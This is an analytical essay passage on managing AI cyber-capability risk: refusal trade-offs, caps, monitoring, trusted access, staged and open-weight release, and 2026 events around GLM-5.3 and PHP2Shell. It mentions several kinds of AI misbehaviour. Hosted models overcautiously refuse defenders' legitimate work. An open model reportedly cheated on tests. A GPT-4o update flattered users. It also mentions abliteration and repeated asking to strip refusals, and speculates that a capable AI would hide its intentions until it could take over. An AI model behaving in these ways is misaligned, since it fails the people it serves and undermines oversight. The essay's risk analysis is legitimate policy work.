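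Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that defenders in the middle of an attack need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious material or get their accounts flagged. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in criticising closed ones. But in its own disclosure, the company denies that the episode is an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice and recommends testing hosted models on real malicious material in advance. A small hospital might not have the hardware to run a capable model itself.

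Other defenders have had similar trouble. Axios reported in August that many were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

A provider that measures s on everyday work can miss this loss. Suppose half of the 300 prevented intrusions come from routine checks and half from emergencies like Hugging Face's. If a filter preserves 95% of the routine benefit but only 20% of the emergency benefit, defenders still prevent about 173 intrusions, so s is 0.58, not 0.95. With r at 0.1, limiting is still better than withholding, but it gives +123 instead of +235. The provider might also record the blocked emergency requests as attacks it had stopped.

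### One policy for everyone who might ask

When many people send a model the same message, it can't give each of them the answer they deserve. Claude's constitution therefore suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the message and asking which response would be best for the whole group. Its example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. The model should probably answer, because most people who ask are probably curious or want to avoid an accident, the information is easy to find, and it gives a would-be poisoner little help.

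The severity of a potential harm can matter more than the number of harmful users. According to the constitution, a model should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. It may carry out other tasks even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because those people can do little damage or the benefit to everyone else is large.

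Suppose one user in a thousand intends harm, and each of the 999 honest users gains v from a full answer. The answer raises the harmful user's chance of success by q, and he would do damage D if he succeeded. Refusing is better than answering fully if q × D is greater than 999 × v.

For the household chemicals, suppose v is $1, D is $1 million, and q is only one in 10,000 because anyone can look the answer up. The expected damage is then $100 and the benefit is $999, so the model should answer. The calculation accounts for free availability in q and severity in D.

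Now suppose the users ask for a working attack on a newly discovered flaw. The 999 honest users each gain $100, for a total of $99,900. If the full answer raises the harmful user's chance of doing $1 million of damage by 50 percentage points, expected damage rises by $500,000, and the answer does far more harm than good. But if a partial answer keeps 80% of the benefit and leaves 10% of the harm, its net benefit is $79,920 − $50,000, or about $30,000. In that case, one harmful user in a thousand is enough reason to refuse everyone the full answer, but not to refuse them all help.

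For a request that could help someone start an epidemic, even one harmful user in a million can be too many. Suppose the honest users gain $1,000 each, or about $1 billion in total. If the epidemic would do $10 trillion of damage and answering raises its probability by 0.1 percentage points, the expected damage is $10 billion. A partial answer that kept 80% of the benefit would be better than a refusal only if it left less than 8% of the expected damage. No provider could measure that reliably for such a rare event, so a fixed refusal makes sense. The constitution forbids giving significant help with a biological attack, whatever the apparent benefits.

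Askell and Carlsmith want the model to be more hesitant about a request for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases, even if the user could find them elsewhere, because giving them without hesitation would be out of character. This reason doesn't depend on how much difference the model's answer is expected to make, and is closer to the view that taking part in a harm can be wrong even when it changes nothing.

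The test is hard to apply because different wordings attract different users. People who ask which chemicals to keep apart probably include fewer poisoners than people who ask for instructions, but once poisoners learn which wording works, they can use it too. A provider should therefore estimate who will send a message after its policy becomes known. It should do the same for messages with claims that a model can't verify. If someone gets information about overdoses by falsely claiming to be a nurse, much of the blame shifts to the liar, but the lie doesn't reduce the harm.

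### Usage caps, monitoring and bans

A cap on weekly scans works even when the provider can't tell what a request is for. If each account may scan 20 programs a week, an intruder searching 2,000 websites a week needs 100 accounts. The cap helps much less against an intruder with a single target, and it doesn't help against a disaster that needs only one dangerous answer. Honest heavy users need a way to apply for a higher cap. A provider can detect some evasion by looking for groups of accounts that share a payment card or network address and all stop just below the cap.

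A provider can monitor accounts for suspicious patterns that a filter on single requests would miss, including tasks that an intruder has split into pieces, and then ban the accounts involved. Monitoring and bans stop repeated misuse better than a first attack, which may be over before anyone notices. A banned intruder can also return under another name.

False alarms are a serious problem because intruders are rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 customers are intruders. Its monitoring flags 90 of them, but also 1% of the honest customers, which is 999 people. If the provider bans everyone it flags, it cuts off about 11 honest customers for every intruder. It can have staff review each account first, but the intruders can keep working during the review.

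Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that customers of the company's most capable models must by default let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The company plans to offer an alternative that monitors data stored in the customer's own systems. A customer investigating a break-in might reasonably prefer this, since its logs may contain passwords and patient records.

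A model doesn't have to catch every misuse if there are other safeguards, as the January 2026 text of the constitution notes. If a filter lets through 10% of the harm and monitoring prevents half of that, 5% remains, assuming the two fail independently. If both rely on the same software to recognise an attack, an attack that one misses will probably get past the other too.

### Trusted access

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes trusted access as a framework based on identity and trust. With this framework, the provider doesn't have to guess a user's purpose from the request. It stops most anonymous intruders, but not an intruder who steals a vetted customer's account or an employee who misuses one.

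For Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on. In June 2026 it added about 150 to the original 50 or so, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and required each new one to meet its security standards first. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. A small programme like this can keep much more of the benefit than its size suggests, because fixing widely used software protects everyone who runs it.

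By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Finding a flaw prevents no intrusions until somebody repairs it, and Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, so that number overstates the protection so far. A partner's list of flaws would also be valuable to a thief.

OpenAI requires stricter verification for stronger capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April. The table shows some of the levels OpenAI listed for Daybreak, its security programme, at the end of November. "Reduced" means the model refuses fewer security requests than it does for ordinary customers.

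| Model | Ordinary access | Blue tier | Red tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, with an exception | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, after separate approval |

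The exception is a Blue user whose organisation has Red approval. That user can also get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approved customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to their own customers.

Some of OpenAI's rules also limit the damage from a stolen account. The reduced safeguards are off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects. Software can connect to GPT-6 Cyber only from a network address on an approved list, so a thief with only a password would not get in.

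The main drawback of trusted access is that many honest users don't qualify. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers to need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion. Anthropic's later three-tier scheme is open to more applicants, but its *Cyber Verification Program* excludes people on the free plan. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. A security firm that fails the vetting may lose business to one that passes, however good its staff are.

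A provider can reduce this drawback by giving everyone a limited version and vetted customers the full one. Anthropic does this with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In the ten-provider example, the public version prevents 240 intrusions and enables 50. If full access for vetted defenders prevents another 50 and enables another 3, the net number of intrusions prevented rises from 190 to 237.

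Vetting failures can stay hidden for a long time. A provider might notice a vetted hospital scanning another company's systems or logging in from an unfamiliar country, but an insider who stays within his normal work will look legitimate.

### Opening in stages

The strictest limit short of withholding a capability is to give it to a few users first and widen access later. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI would initially give the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, including companies in its trusted access programme and the US government. OpenAI planned to extend access through the Blue tier once it was confident that the safeguards were calibrated correctly. At the end of November, users with only Blue approval still had Astra with its standard safeguards.

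The head start helps only the defenders in the first group. Attackers may get similar capabilities while other defenders are still waiting for access. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The head start also shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

Opening the tool in stages can also help the provider find mistakes before they affect many people, but the provider will learn less about r than about s. Suppose the provider first opens the tool to 1% of its customers for three months. If the limit leaves 10% of the harm, the trial will lead to about 0.1 intrusions, and if it leaves 60%, about 0.8. Either way, there will most likely be none or one, so the provider can't tell a good limit from a bad one by counting intrusions.

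Using vetted defenders as testers makes this worse, because they will soon discover which legitimate tasks a model refuses but have little reason to attack its safeguards. A provider that wants to know r before widening access has to pay skilled people to try to get past the limit for as long as a real intruder would.

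## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

A provider that sets a limit too loosely on a hosted model can tighten it the same day. If it publishes the weights of its flaw-finding model, it can't correct the mistake this way, because people can run and alter the model on their own machines. Usage caps, vetting and bans then apply only to customers who still use the provider's servers.

### What publication changes

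*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, because existing copies would keep working even if the company removed the file from its own pages.

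The developer also can't see what people do with the model. If an intruder runs the flaw-finder on their own computer, the developer has no account to flag or requests to monitor. It may hear about an attack and not know that its model contributed to it.

Safeguards don't last long either. Filters that run alongside a model do nothing if the user leaves them switched off. Refusals trained into the weights take slightly more effort to remove. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks but complied after being asked again a few times. Anthropic tried a technique called abliteration, which alters a model's weights to suppress refusals, on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*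 (Kumari, 2026) reports that refusals weakened while the model could still do most of its normal work.

Most intruders don't need to learn how to remove a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove them and republish the model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues have counted thousands of text models altered in this way that are already available.

Hardware is a more lasting obstacle. The German site KIberblick says in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that running that model takes at least 217 gigabytes, which it calls a brutal hurdle. But intruders can rent computers, and large criminal groups can afford to buy them.

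The properties that make an open-weight model hard to control also make it useful. A hospital can search its own systems without sending patient records to anyone or worrying that the provider will change or withdraw the model. Researchers can study the weights directly, as one of AISI's own teams does. Open-weight models can also be cheap, for attackers as well as defenders. In AISI's tests, one long run at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with each of two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

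People disagree about how much defenders gain overall. The standard example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July break-in. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the company's chief executive says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, and Papadatos, a critic, calls that overstated.

### The sums for the flaw-finder

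The rule for comparing limits on a hosted tool also works here. Suppose publishing the weights keeps all of the benefit and 95% of the harm, because a few intruders can't get the hardware to run the model. The published model then prevents 300 intrusions a year and enables 475, a net increase of 175. Withholding it would leave the number of intrusions unchanged, and the limited hosted version would prevent a net 190.

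Publishing the weights could raise the benefit above 300 prevented intrusions by reaching defenders who can't use a hosted service. The published model would have to prevent 475 to break even, and 665 to do as well as the limited hosted version.

Publishing a model's weights also weakens the limits that rival providers have set. Suppose all ten providers sell limited versions, which together enable 100 intrusions instead of 1,000. If one of them publishes an unrestricted model, intruders turned away by the other nine can use it, and the total could rise by 850 to 950. If the other nine were selling without limits, publication would add almost none. The fact that others offer the same capability is therefore a poor reason to publish weights when they offer it only with safeguards.

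Publishing a model's weights is also risky because it can't be undone. Suppose the published model would prevent 400 intrusions a year, and the developer thinks unrestricted use is equally likely to enable 100 or 500. With 95% of that harm remaining, the net number of intrusions prevented by publishing is +305 a year in the good case and −75 in the bad one, an average of +115. Hosting with the earlier limit gives +230 or +190, an average of +210. But a developer that hosts first and learns which case it is in can then publish in the good case and keep hosting in the bad one, which averages about +248 a year from then on. If it had published immediately, it would be stuck at −75 in the bad case.

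That advantage depends on learning which case it is, but a year of hosting the model without incident would reveal little about what intruders could do with the weights.

### Options short of withholding

Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, recommend choosing from a range of release channels instead of asking only whether to publish. For example, a developer could host the model first and release the weights later if tests go well, or let approved users download the weights. Controlled downloads suit a hospital that can't send its data elsewhere, but the control lasts only until one approved user leaks the file.

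Delay alone postpones both the harm and the benefit, as in the earlier calculation about a rival's release. It works better if defenders can use a hosted version in the meantime, because they can find and fix flaws before intruders get the weights. Those fixes remain useful after publication.

A developer can also publish a weaker model and keep the strongest one on its own servers. The weaker model might be good enough to check a small shop's website for security flaws but not to plan an attack on a bank. This approach could also preserve much of the research value, since some AI safety researchers think their field mostly experiments on small open models and makes little use of the largest ones.

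The developer has to judge a weaker model by the most dangerous version somebody could make from it. Tse and colleagues therefore want a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They would also base the amount of testing on how the model compares with the best closed models, with the lightest checks for models well below them. This is practical for small developers, but the best closed models improve every few months, so a model that needed intensive testing last year might need very little this year even though it is no less dangerous.

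The table compares these options for the flaw-finder, with invented figures for the weaker model and the filter.

| Option | Intrusions prevented | Intrusions enabled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the full model | 300 | 475 | 175 more |
| Publish it after a filter removes half of its skill at both repair and attack | 150 | about 238 | about 88 more |
| Publish a weaker model that keeps 50% of the benefit and 15% of the harm | 150 | 75 | 75 fewer |
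| Host the full model with limits | 240 | 50 | 190 fewer |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 | None |

No common rule requires developers to consider these options. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose requiring developers to demonstrate safety before each step towards openness. Placing the burden of proof on developers is sensible because publishing weights cannot be reversed, but they can rarely prove that a capable model is safe.

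### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training text. Refusals only hide what a model knows, so someone who downloads the model can get at that knowledge by suppressing them. If the knowledge is missing, they have to teach it to the model, which takes suitable data and some expertise.

The evidence for filtering training data is fairly good in biology. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering significantly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. Models trained on filtered data are also much harder to teach harmful behaviour later than models patched after training, and Tse and colleagues report no loss on unrelated tasks. One team's filter took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

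Filtering training data doesn't always work. OpenAI's researchers found one version ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that implementation details matter. But developers seldom publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily compare the successes with the failure. Studies so far suggest that removing a whole field of science or engineering works better than removing a narrow topic.

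A model may be able to use facts that were filtered out of its training data if it can search the web or read a scientific paper that a user uploads. A novice would still have to know which papers to look for, so the filter continues to help against the least skilled people.

Biology suits this method because most customers want help with programming or office work, so a developer can remove much of virology without spoiling the model for them. The model becomes less useful to virologists, but there are few enough of them for a hosted service to vet.

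Hacking is much harder to separate from ordinary programming, because attacking a program takes the same knowledge of memory, networks and common mistakes as writing it properly. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a capability so closely tied to a beneficial one. As the table shows, when a tool enables more intrusions than it prevents, a filter that removes equal shares of both reduces the loss but can't turn it into a gain. Removing everything only brings the net effect to zero, the same as withholding.

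Developers have some control over how good a model becomes at hacking. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks to make it better at finding flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A company that plans to publish a model's weights can leave out that training, even if it can't remove what the model learns from ordinary code.

### How OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss

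OpenAI released its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the study that contributed to the decision to release them. OpenAI's researchers assumed that somebody would try to make the model dangerous, so they tried to do this themselves.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with a method it called *malicious fine-tuning*, which means training the finished model further to make it as capable as possible in a harmful field. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating threats, gave the model a web browser, and trained it by rewarding successful attempts. For hacking, it trained the model to write and run code in capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a prepared system.

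The altered gpt-oss did worse in both fields than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" level of risk in its safety framework. Compared with other open-weight models, it might marginally increase biological capability but did not substantially advance what was available, and OpenAI published the weights.

The gap between open-weight and closed models in biology may be small. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Other open-weight models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score for human experts.

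Of the two comparisons, the one with o3 ties the decision to a fixed level of risk. If o3 was below High, then gpt-oss was too, because it remained weaker than o3 even after OpenAI's specialists had tried to make it as dangerous as they could. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but any mistake in assessing o3 carries over to gpt-oss.

Comparing a model with other open models has the same weakness as using any post-AI baseline, because each dangerous release raises the baseline risk and makes the next release look safer. The problem is worse for open weights than for hosted services, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

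The study also estimates the worst case only as of August 2025. People who still have the weights in 2028 will have better training methods and better software to connect the model to. OpenAI's specialists probably did more than most criminals could have done at the time. That leaves some margin of safety, but it shrinks every year, and OpenAI can't undo the release.

### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

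Some AI safety researchers don't oppose publishing weights, even for models considerably more dangerous than gpt-oss. A 2025 estimate from that community is that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability. The accompanying conclusion was still that the people most worried about AI should not campaign against such releases.

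The estimate starts from COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, and assumes that open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19.

Nearly all of the total therefore comes from a rare event, and the most important input is how many reasonably competent people would try to cause one. Nobody has good data on this number, which could grow quickly if an early attack got so much attention that others copied it, as has happened with mass shootings. With a tenth as many competent attackers, the estimate would be closer to 10,000 deaths.

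Most of the 153 novices in the trial failed with the models of mid-2025. This doesn't refute the estimate, which applies to models that are already a significant help.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year amount to a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. For ordinary benefits to outweigh that loss, publishing the weights would have to raise world output by about 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same model as a hosted service would. Under the estimate's assumptions this is unlikely, so the release would be wrong on these grounds alone.

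The argument for tolerating it depends on a larger danger. In the same estimate, the chance of AI systems taking control from humans is about 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI risks are perhaps 20% of the world's population. Published weights let people outside the companies do safety research that needs full access to a model, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. If either effect slightly reduces the chance of takeover, it could prevent more deaths than the weapons cause.

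The reduction doesn't have to be large. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, so each year of publication would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered that toll by one part in 16,000. If AI were instead expected to kill one person in a thousand, or 8 million people, the reduction would have to be one part in 80, which is much harder to believe. The conclusion depends mainly on a very high estimate of the danger from takeover.

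The argument for publishing also assumes that published weights reduce the danger on balance, but they might help more people build dangerous systems. Companies could provide most of the same research benefit, with far fewer drawbacks, by giving outside researchers better access to their closed models.

The paper that makes this estimate doesn't recommend releasing such models, and it describes releasing them without some legitimate, impartial decision as aggressive. It favours holding companies to their existing safety policies, filtering virology out of the training data, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. It would also consider publication harmful for more capable models, such as ones that could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

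These numbers fall within one limit in the British safety guidelines but exceed another. Spread over 8 billion people, 100,000 deaths a year amount to a yearly risk of 1 in 80,000 for each person, well within the limit for the public. But an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic, which could kill millions, is five times the highest tolerable chance of an accident that kills 50 people.

### The case for waiting

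The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar practical conclusion through different reasoning in August 2026. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he says he is neutral about open weights, doubts they are sustainable in the long run, and would rather wait for trouble than spend political effort on preventing it.

He argues from how governments behave. People hate paying to prepare for a disaster but readily accept drastic measures after a small one. He concludes that campaigners should save their effort for dangers where the first small disaster would come too late. He includes AI takeover among these because a very capable system would hide its intentions until it could win.

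Criminal hacking isn't in that group. Alexander expects it to cause billions of dollars in damage, followed by a panic and a ban, long before the internet collapses. Defenders with open models might cope instead. That would surprise him, but he thinks the benefits of open weights are large enough to let them try.

He finds biological terrorism more worrying but applies the same reasoning. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that governments would act at that earlier stage, when someone who would have killed one person with mailed anthrax kills two.

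The median of zero is consistent with an expected toll of 100,000 deaths a year, since one catastrophe in 300 years that killed 30 million people would produce both. Alexander's case depends on an attack providing a warning before models can help attackers enormously, and he acknowledges the strongest objection, that attacks are rare and AI progress is fast. Suppose one year passes between models that help a little and models that help enormously. If AI-assisted attacks occur at random about once every two years, the chance of at least one during that year is only 39%. If they occur about four times a year, the chance is 98%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent, which would strengthen his argument by making a warning more likely.

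A warning is also less useful for open weights than for a hosted service. A ban after the first deaths would stop later releases, but it wouldn't remove models already on people's computers. Waiting for a warning is reasonable only if the models published before it are mostly harmless compared with the ones a ban would stop. That is plausible for ordinary hacking, where smaller attacks are common and intruders need new flaws as old ones are repaired, but it is much less certain for a pandemic.

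### From Mythos Preview to an open-weight rival

Hacking was the first real test of these arguments. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it warned that the effects on economies and national security could be severe if such capabilities reached people who would not use them safely. Three days later the podcast host Rob Wiblin said the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

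How long the restriction could protect anyone depended partly on how far open models lagged behind closed ones. AISI first published a measurement of this gap in July. GLM-5.2, an open model Z.ai had released in June, did about as well on 70 short tests of particular hacking skills as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the simulations because it has fewer of them. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models from most of 2025.

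The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability at the level of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks. But both comparisons used models older than Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would reproduce the recent jump, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noted that none had yet done so.

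In the same month, large technology companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. According to Alexander, the signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and over a hundred others. He says supporters argue that criminals will get open models regardless, so honest people should have them too. Anthropic was the most notable company not to sign. It said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander calls this statement ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

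On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights, saying the model had become better at finding flaws than planned and needed more safety work. It gave selected security partners access first, then published the weights on 28 August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Z.ai reported a larger improvement in exploiting flaws than in finding them. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, the score rose from 77.2 for GLM-5.2 to 84.5, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it rose from 24.4 to 54.4, though both of those closed models scored higher.

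Anthropic then tested both models on flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. In another test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with eight hours of computer work and 20 minutes of human attention. Anthropic has an interest in showing that open rivals are dangerous, but these results also imply that its restrictions had gained less time than it might have hoped.

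An outside company, Irregular, reached a more moderate assessment. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks and completed three of them at least once, the best result the company had seen from an open-weight model. In separate tests, the model looked for flaws in open-source code. It made some use of code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. Its scores on well-known software may therefore overstate how well it would do on private systems, such as a hospital's.

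### The October wave

Between 16 and 23 October, five serious security problems became public, and people in the field began to call the month "Black October". The most important were two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by around 70% of websites. These flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger take control of a server.

Two security firms found the PHP flaws without open-weight models. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, Calif used OpenAI's models and Wiz used its own. Both firms were working defensively and alerted the PHP Foundation, but details leaked well before the Foundation had a fix ready on 21 October. Volunteers did much of the work on the fix. According to figures from the network company Cloudflare, reported in CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026), attempted attacks reached tens of thousands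 within 45 minutes of publication and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes confirmed break-ins as much rarer than attempts, because an attacker has to adapt the method to each target. The clearest case it reports is a campaign that took control of 24 firewalls in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including two that belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Criminals also used flaws in the media software Plex to install cryptocurrency miners. Hacktron knew of no public reports that anyone had exploited the most severe of the new flaws, which was in the code-hosting software GitLab.

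Soon afterwards, Epoch AI published a study of GLM-5.3 and the *patch gap*, the time between a developer making a repair visible in public code and users receiving the update. During that time, an attacker can read the repair to learn what was wrong. A Russian-language report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), says that the researchers gave the model a version of the Firefox browser and the public changes made since. The model built attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000. An attacker could have stolen files from someone's computer just by getting them to visit a prepared web page.

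The attacks also relied on an undisclosed flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. The same approach failed against Chrome after roughly $100,000 was spent. The study shows that an open-weight model can do something a criminal would pay for, but not that any criminal has used one this way.

In November, the security company Check Point reported PHP2Shell attacks on organisations in several countries. The same month, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) described a Linux flaw that an Anthropic employee had reported and for which Claude had written a working attack. About 2.1 million servers were reachable through the feature involved, and someone already seemed to be searching for vulnerable ones. By 6 November there had been no mass exploitation.

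### What open models can be blamed for

None of these reports links a real break-in to an open-weight model. The closest case is the firewall campaign. The security firm Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' servers, but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack. Even if AI did write it, the tools don't show whether the model was open-weight or hosted.

An experiment by Hacktron suggests that open models were not yet much use for PHP2Shell. Hacktron asked models to adapt an existing attack to a new target. The leading closed models succeeded in hours, but none of the open models it tested succeeded. Hacktron expects this gap to shrink.

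The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a hosted one. The provider of a hosted model has records that can connect an account to a crime, but when someone uses downloaded weights, investigators have to find the attacker's own computer. Some of the October attacks may have involved GLM-5.3 without anyone being able to tell.

A few weeks before the wave, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, said that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that there was little sign of change a month after Z.ai published its weights. He predicted faster growth in ordinary incidents rather than a new kind of disaster.

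In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) returned to the claim on 30 October. He largely stands by it but says he is nervous, and he is no longer sure "fine" is the right word for companies being forced into an expensive change in how they maintain software. He also gives more credit to people who warned of a period of instability without predicting catastrophe. He thinks Epoch AI's Firefox attack supports his main point, because finding a flaw is only one step in doing harm, and a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

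The October events don't resolve a weakness in his original comparison. GLM-5.3 arrived after selected defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos Preview to find flaws, and had repaired some of them. A quiet September is therefore poor evidence of what would have happened if criminals had received the same capability in April, before that work began. One month was also very little time for attackers to learn to use the model and for victims to discover the break-ins.

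The months between April and August matter more to the next developer than the argument over blame. Z.ai's two-week delay gave its partners some time to prepare, but hardly enough to repair software that millions of people use. A developer that now publishes a model no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 adds little harm and little protection. If the model could adapt the PHP attack in hours, publishing its weights would give intruders a capability that Hacktron couldn't get from the open models it tried. The developer would need to give defenders a much longer head start first.

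## What users and businesses that build on models owe

After a developer releases a model, other people decide how to use it. A student asks it questions, a university pays for 20,000 accounts, a shop builds it into a website, and somebody removes the refusals from an open-weight copy and uploads it. All of them may add to a shared harm, but they differ greatly in how much they add, whether others would add it anyway, and whether they can undo it.

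### Four ways to contribute

Everyday use usually adds very little to a shared risk. In the earlier example, an honest customer's account with the flaw-finder added an expected 0.02 intrusions a year. If a student doesn't ask a chatbot a question, nobody else asks it for her, so she saves the electricity unless chips are so scarce that another customer's request runs instead. She can also stop using the chatbot at any time, though stopping doesn't remove past emissions.

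Paying a developer helps fund its next model. Bowman, in *Against Vibes Part 2*, doubts that this matters, because he thinks the industry depends on investors' money and loses money on most subscriptions. He claims that it would be just as powerful if everyone on Earth boycotted it. That overstates the case, since investors presumably expect customers to pay eventually. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that revenue at the fastest-growing developer has been rising about tenfold a year. But one subscription is a tiny part of that revenue, and the subscriber can cancel it next month. Bowman worries more about people who promote AI uncritically or help deploy it widely, though he still largely refuses to pay for it himself.

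A business that builds a product on a model makes choices for all its customers at once. Suppose a shop's website gets a million page views a month and has a model write a summary for each one. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, puts a short chatbot answer at 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, the summaries use about 4,100 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. If the shop instead adds a button to request a summary, and only 2% of visitors use it, the total falls to about 80 kWh.

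The business may also know more about its customers than the model's provider does. A company that puts the flaw-finder into a tool for maintaining websites can make customers prove they control a site before scanning it, for example by placing a code on it. This would take honest customers a few minutes and stop many intruders, though some would move to a competitor without such checks. If the check works badly, the company can change it.

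Redistributing an altered open-weight model can add far more to the risk. Publishing the full flaw-finder enabled 475 intrusions a year. Suppose 75 of them come from intruders who can run the model but can't remove its refusals, and so must wait for someone to upload an altered copy. A hobbyist who uploads one a month earlier than anyone else would have adds about six intrusions, as many as 300 honest accounts add in a year. The hobbyist can delete the upload but not the copies other people have made. Someone who uploads another version when equally capable ones are easy to find adds much less.

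Hosting an altered model is easier to undo than sharing its files, because the host can shut down the server. The host should take over the original developer's duty to cap use and ban accounts. People who share files have to take more care before uploading. They should test whether their changes weakened the model's refusals, which can happen even if they only meant to improve its Portuguese, and repair any damage.

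### Should a university restrict AI?

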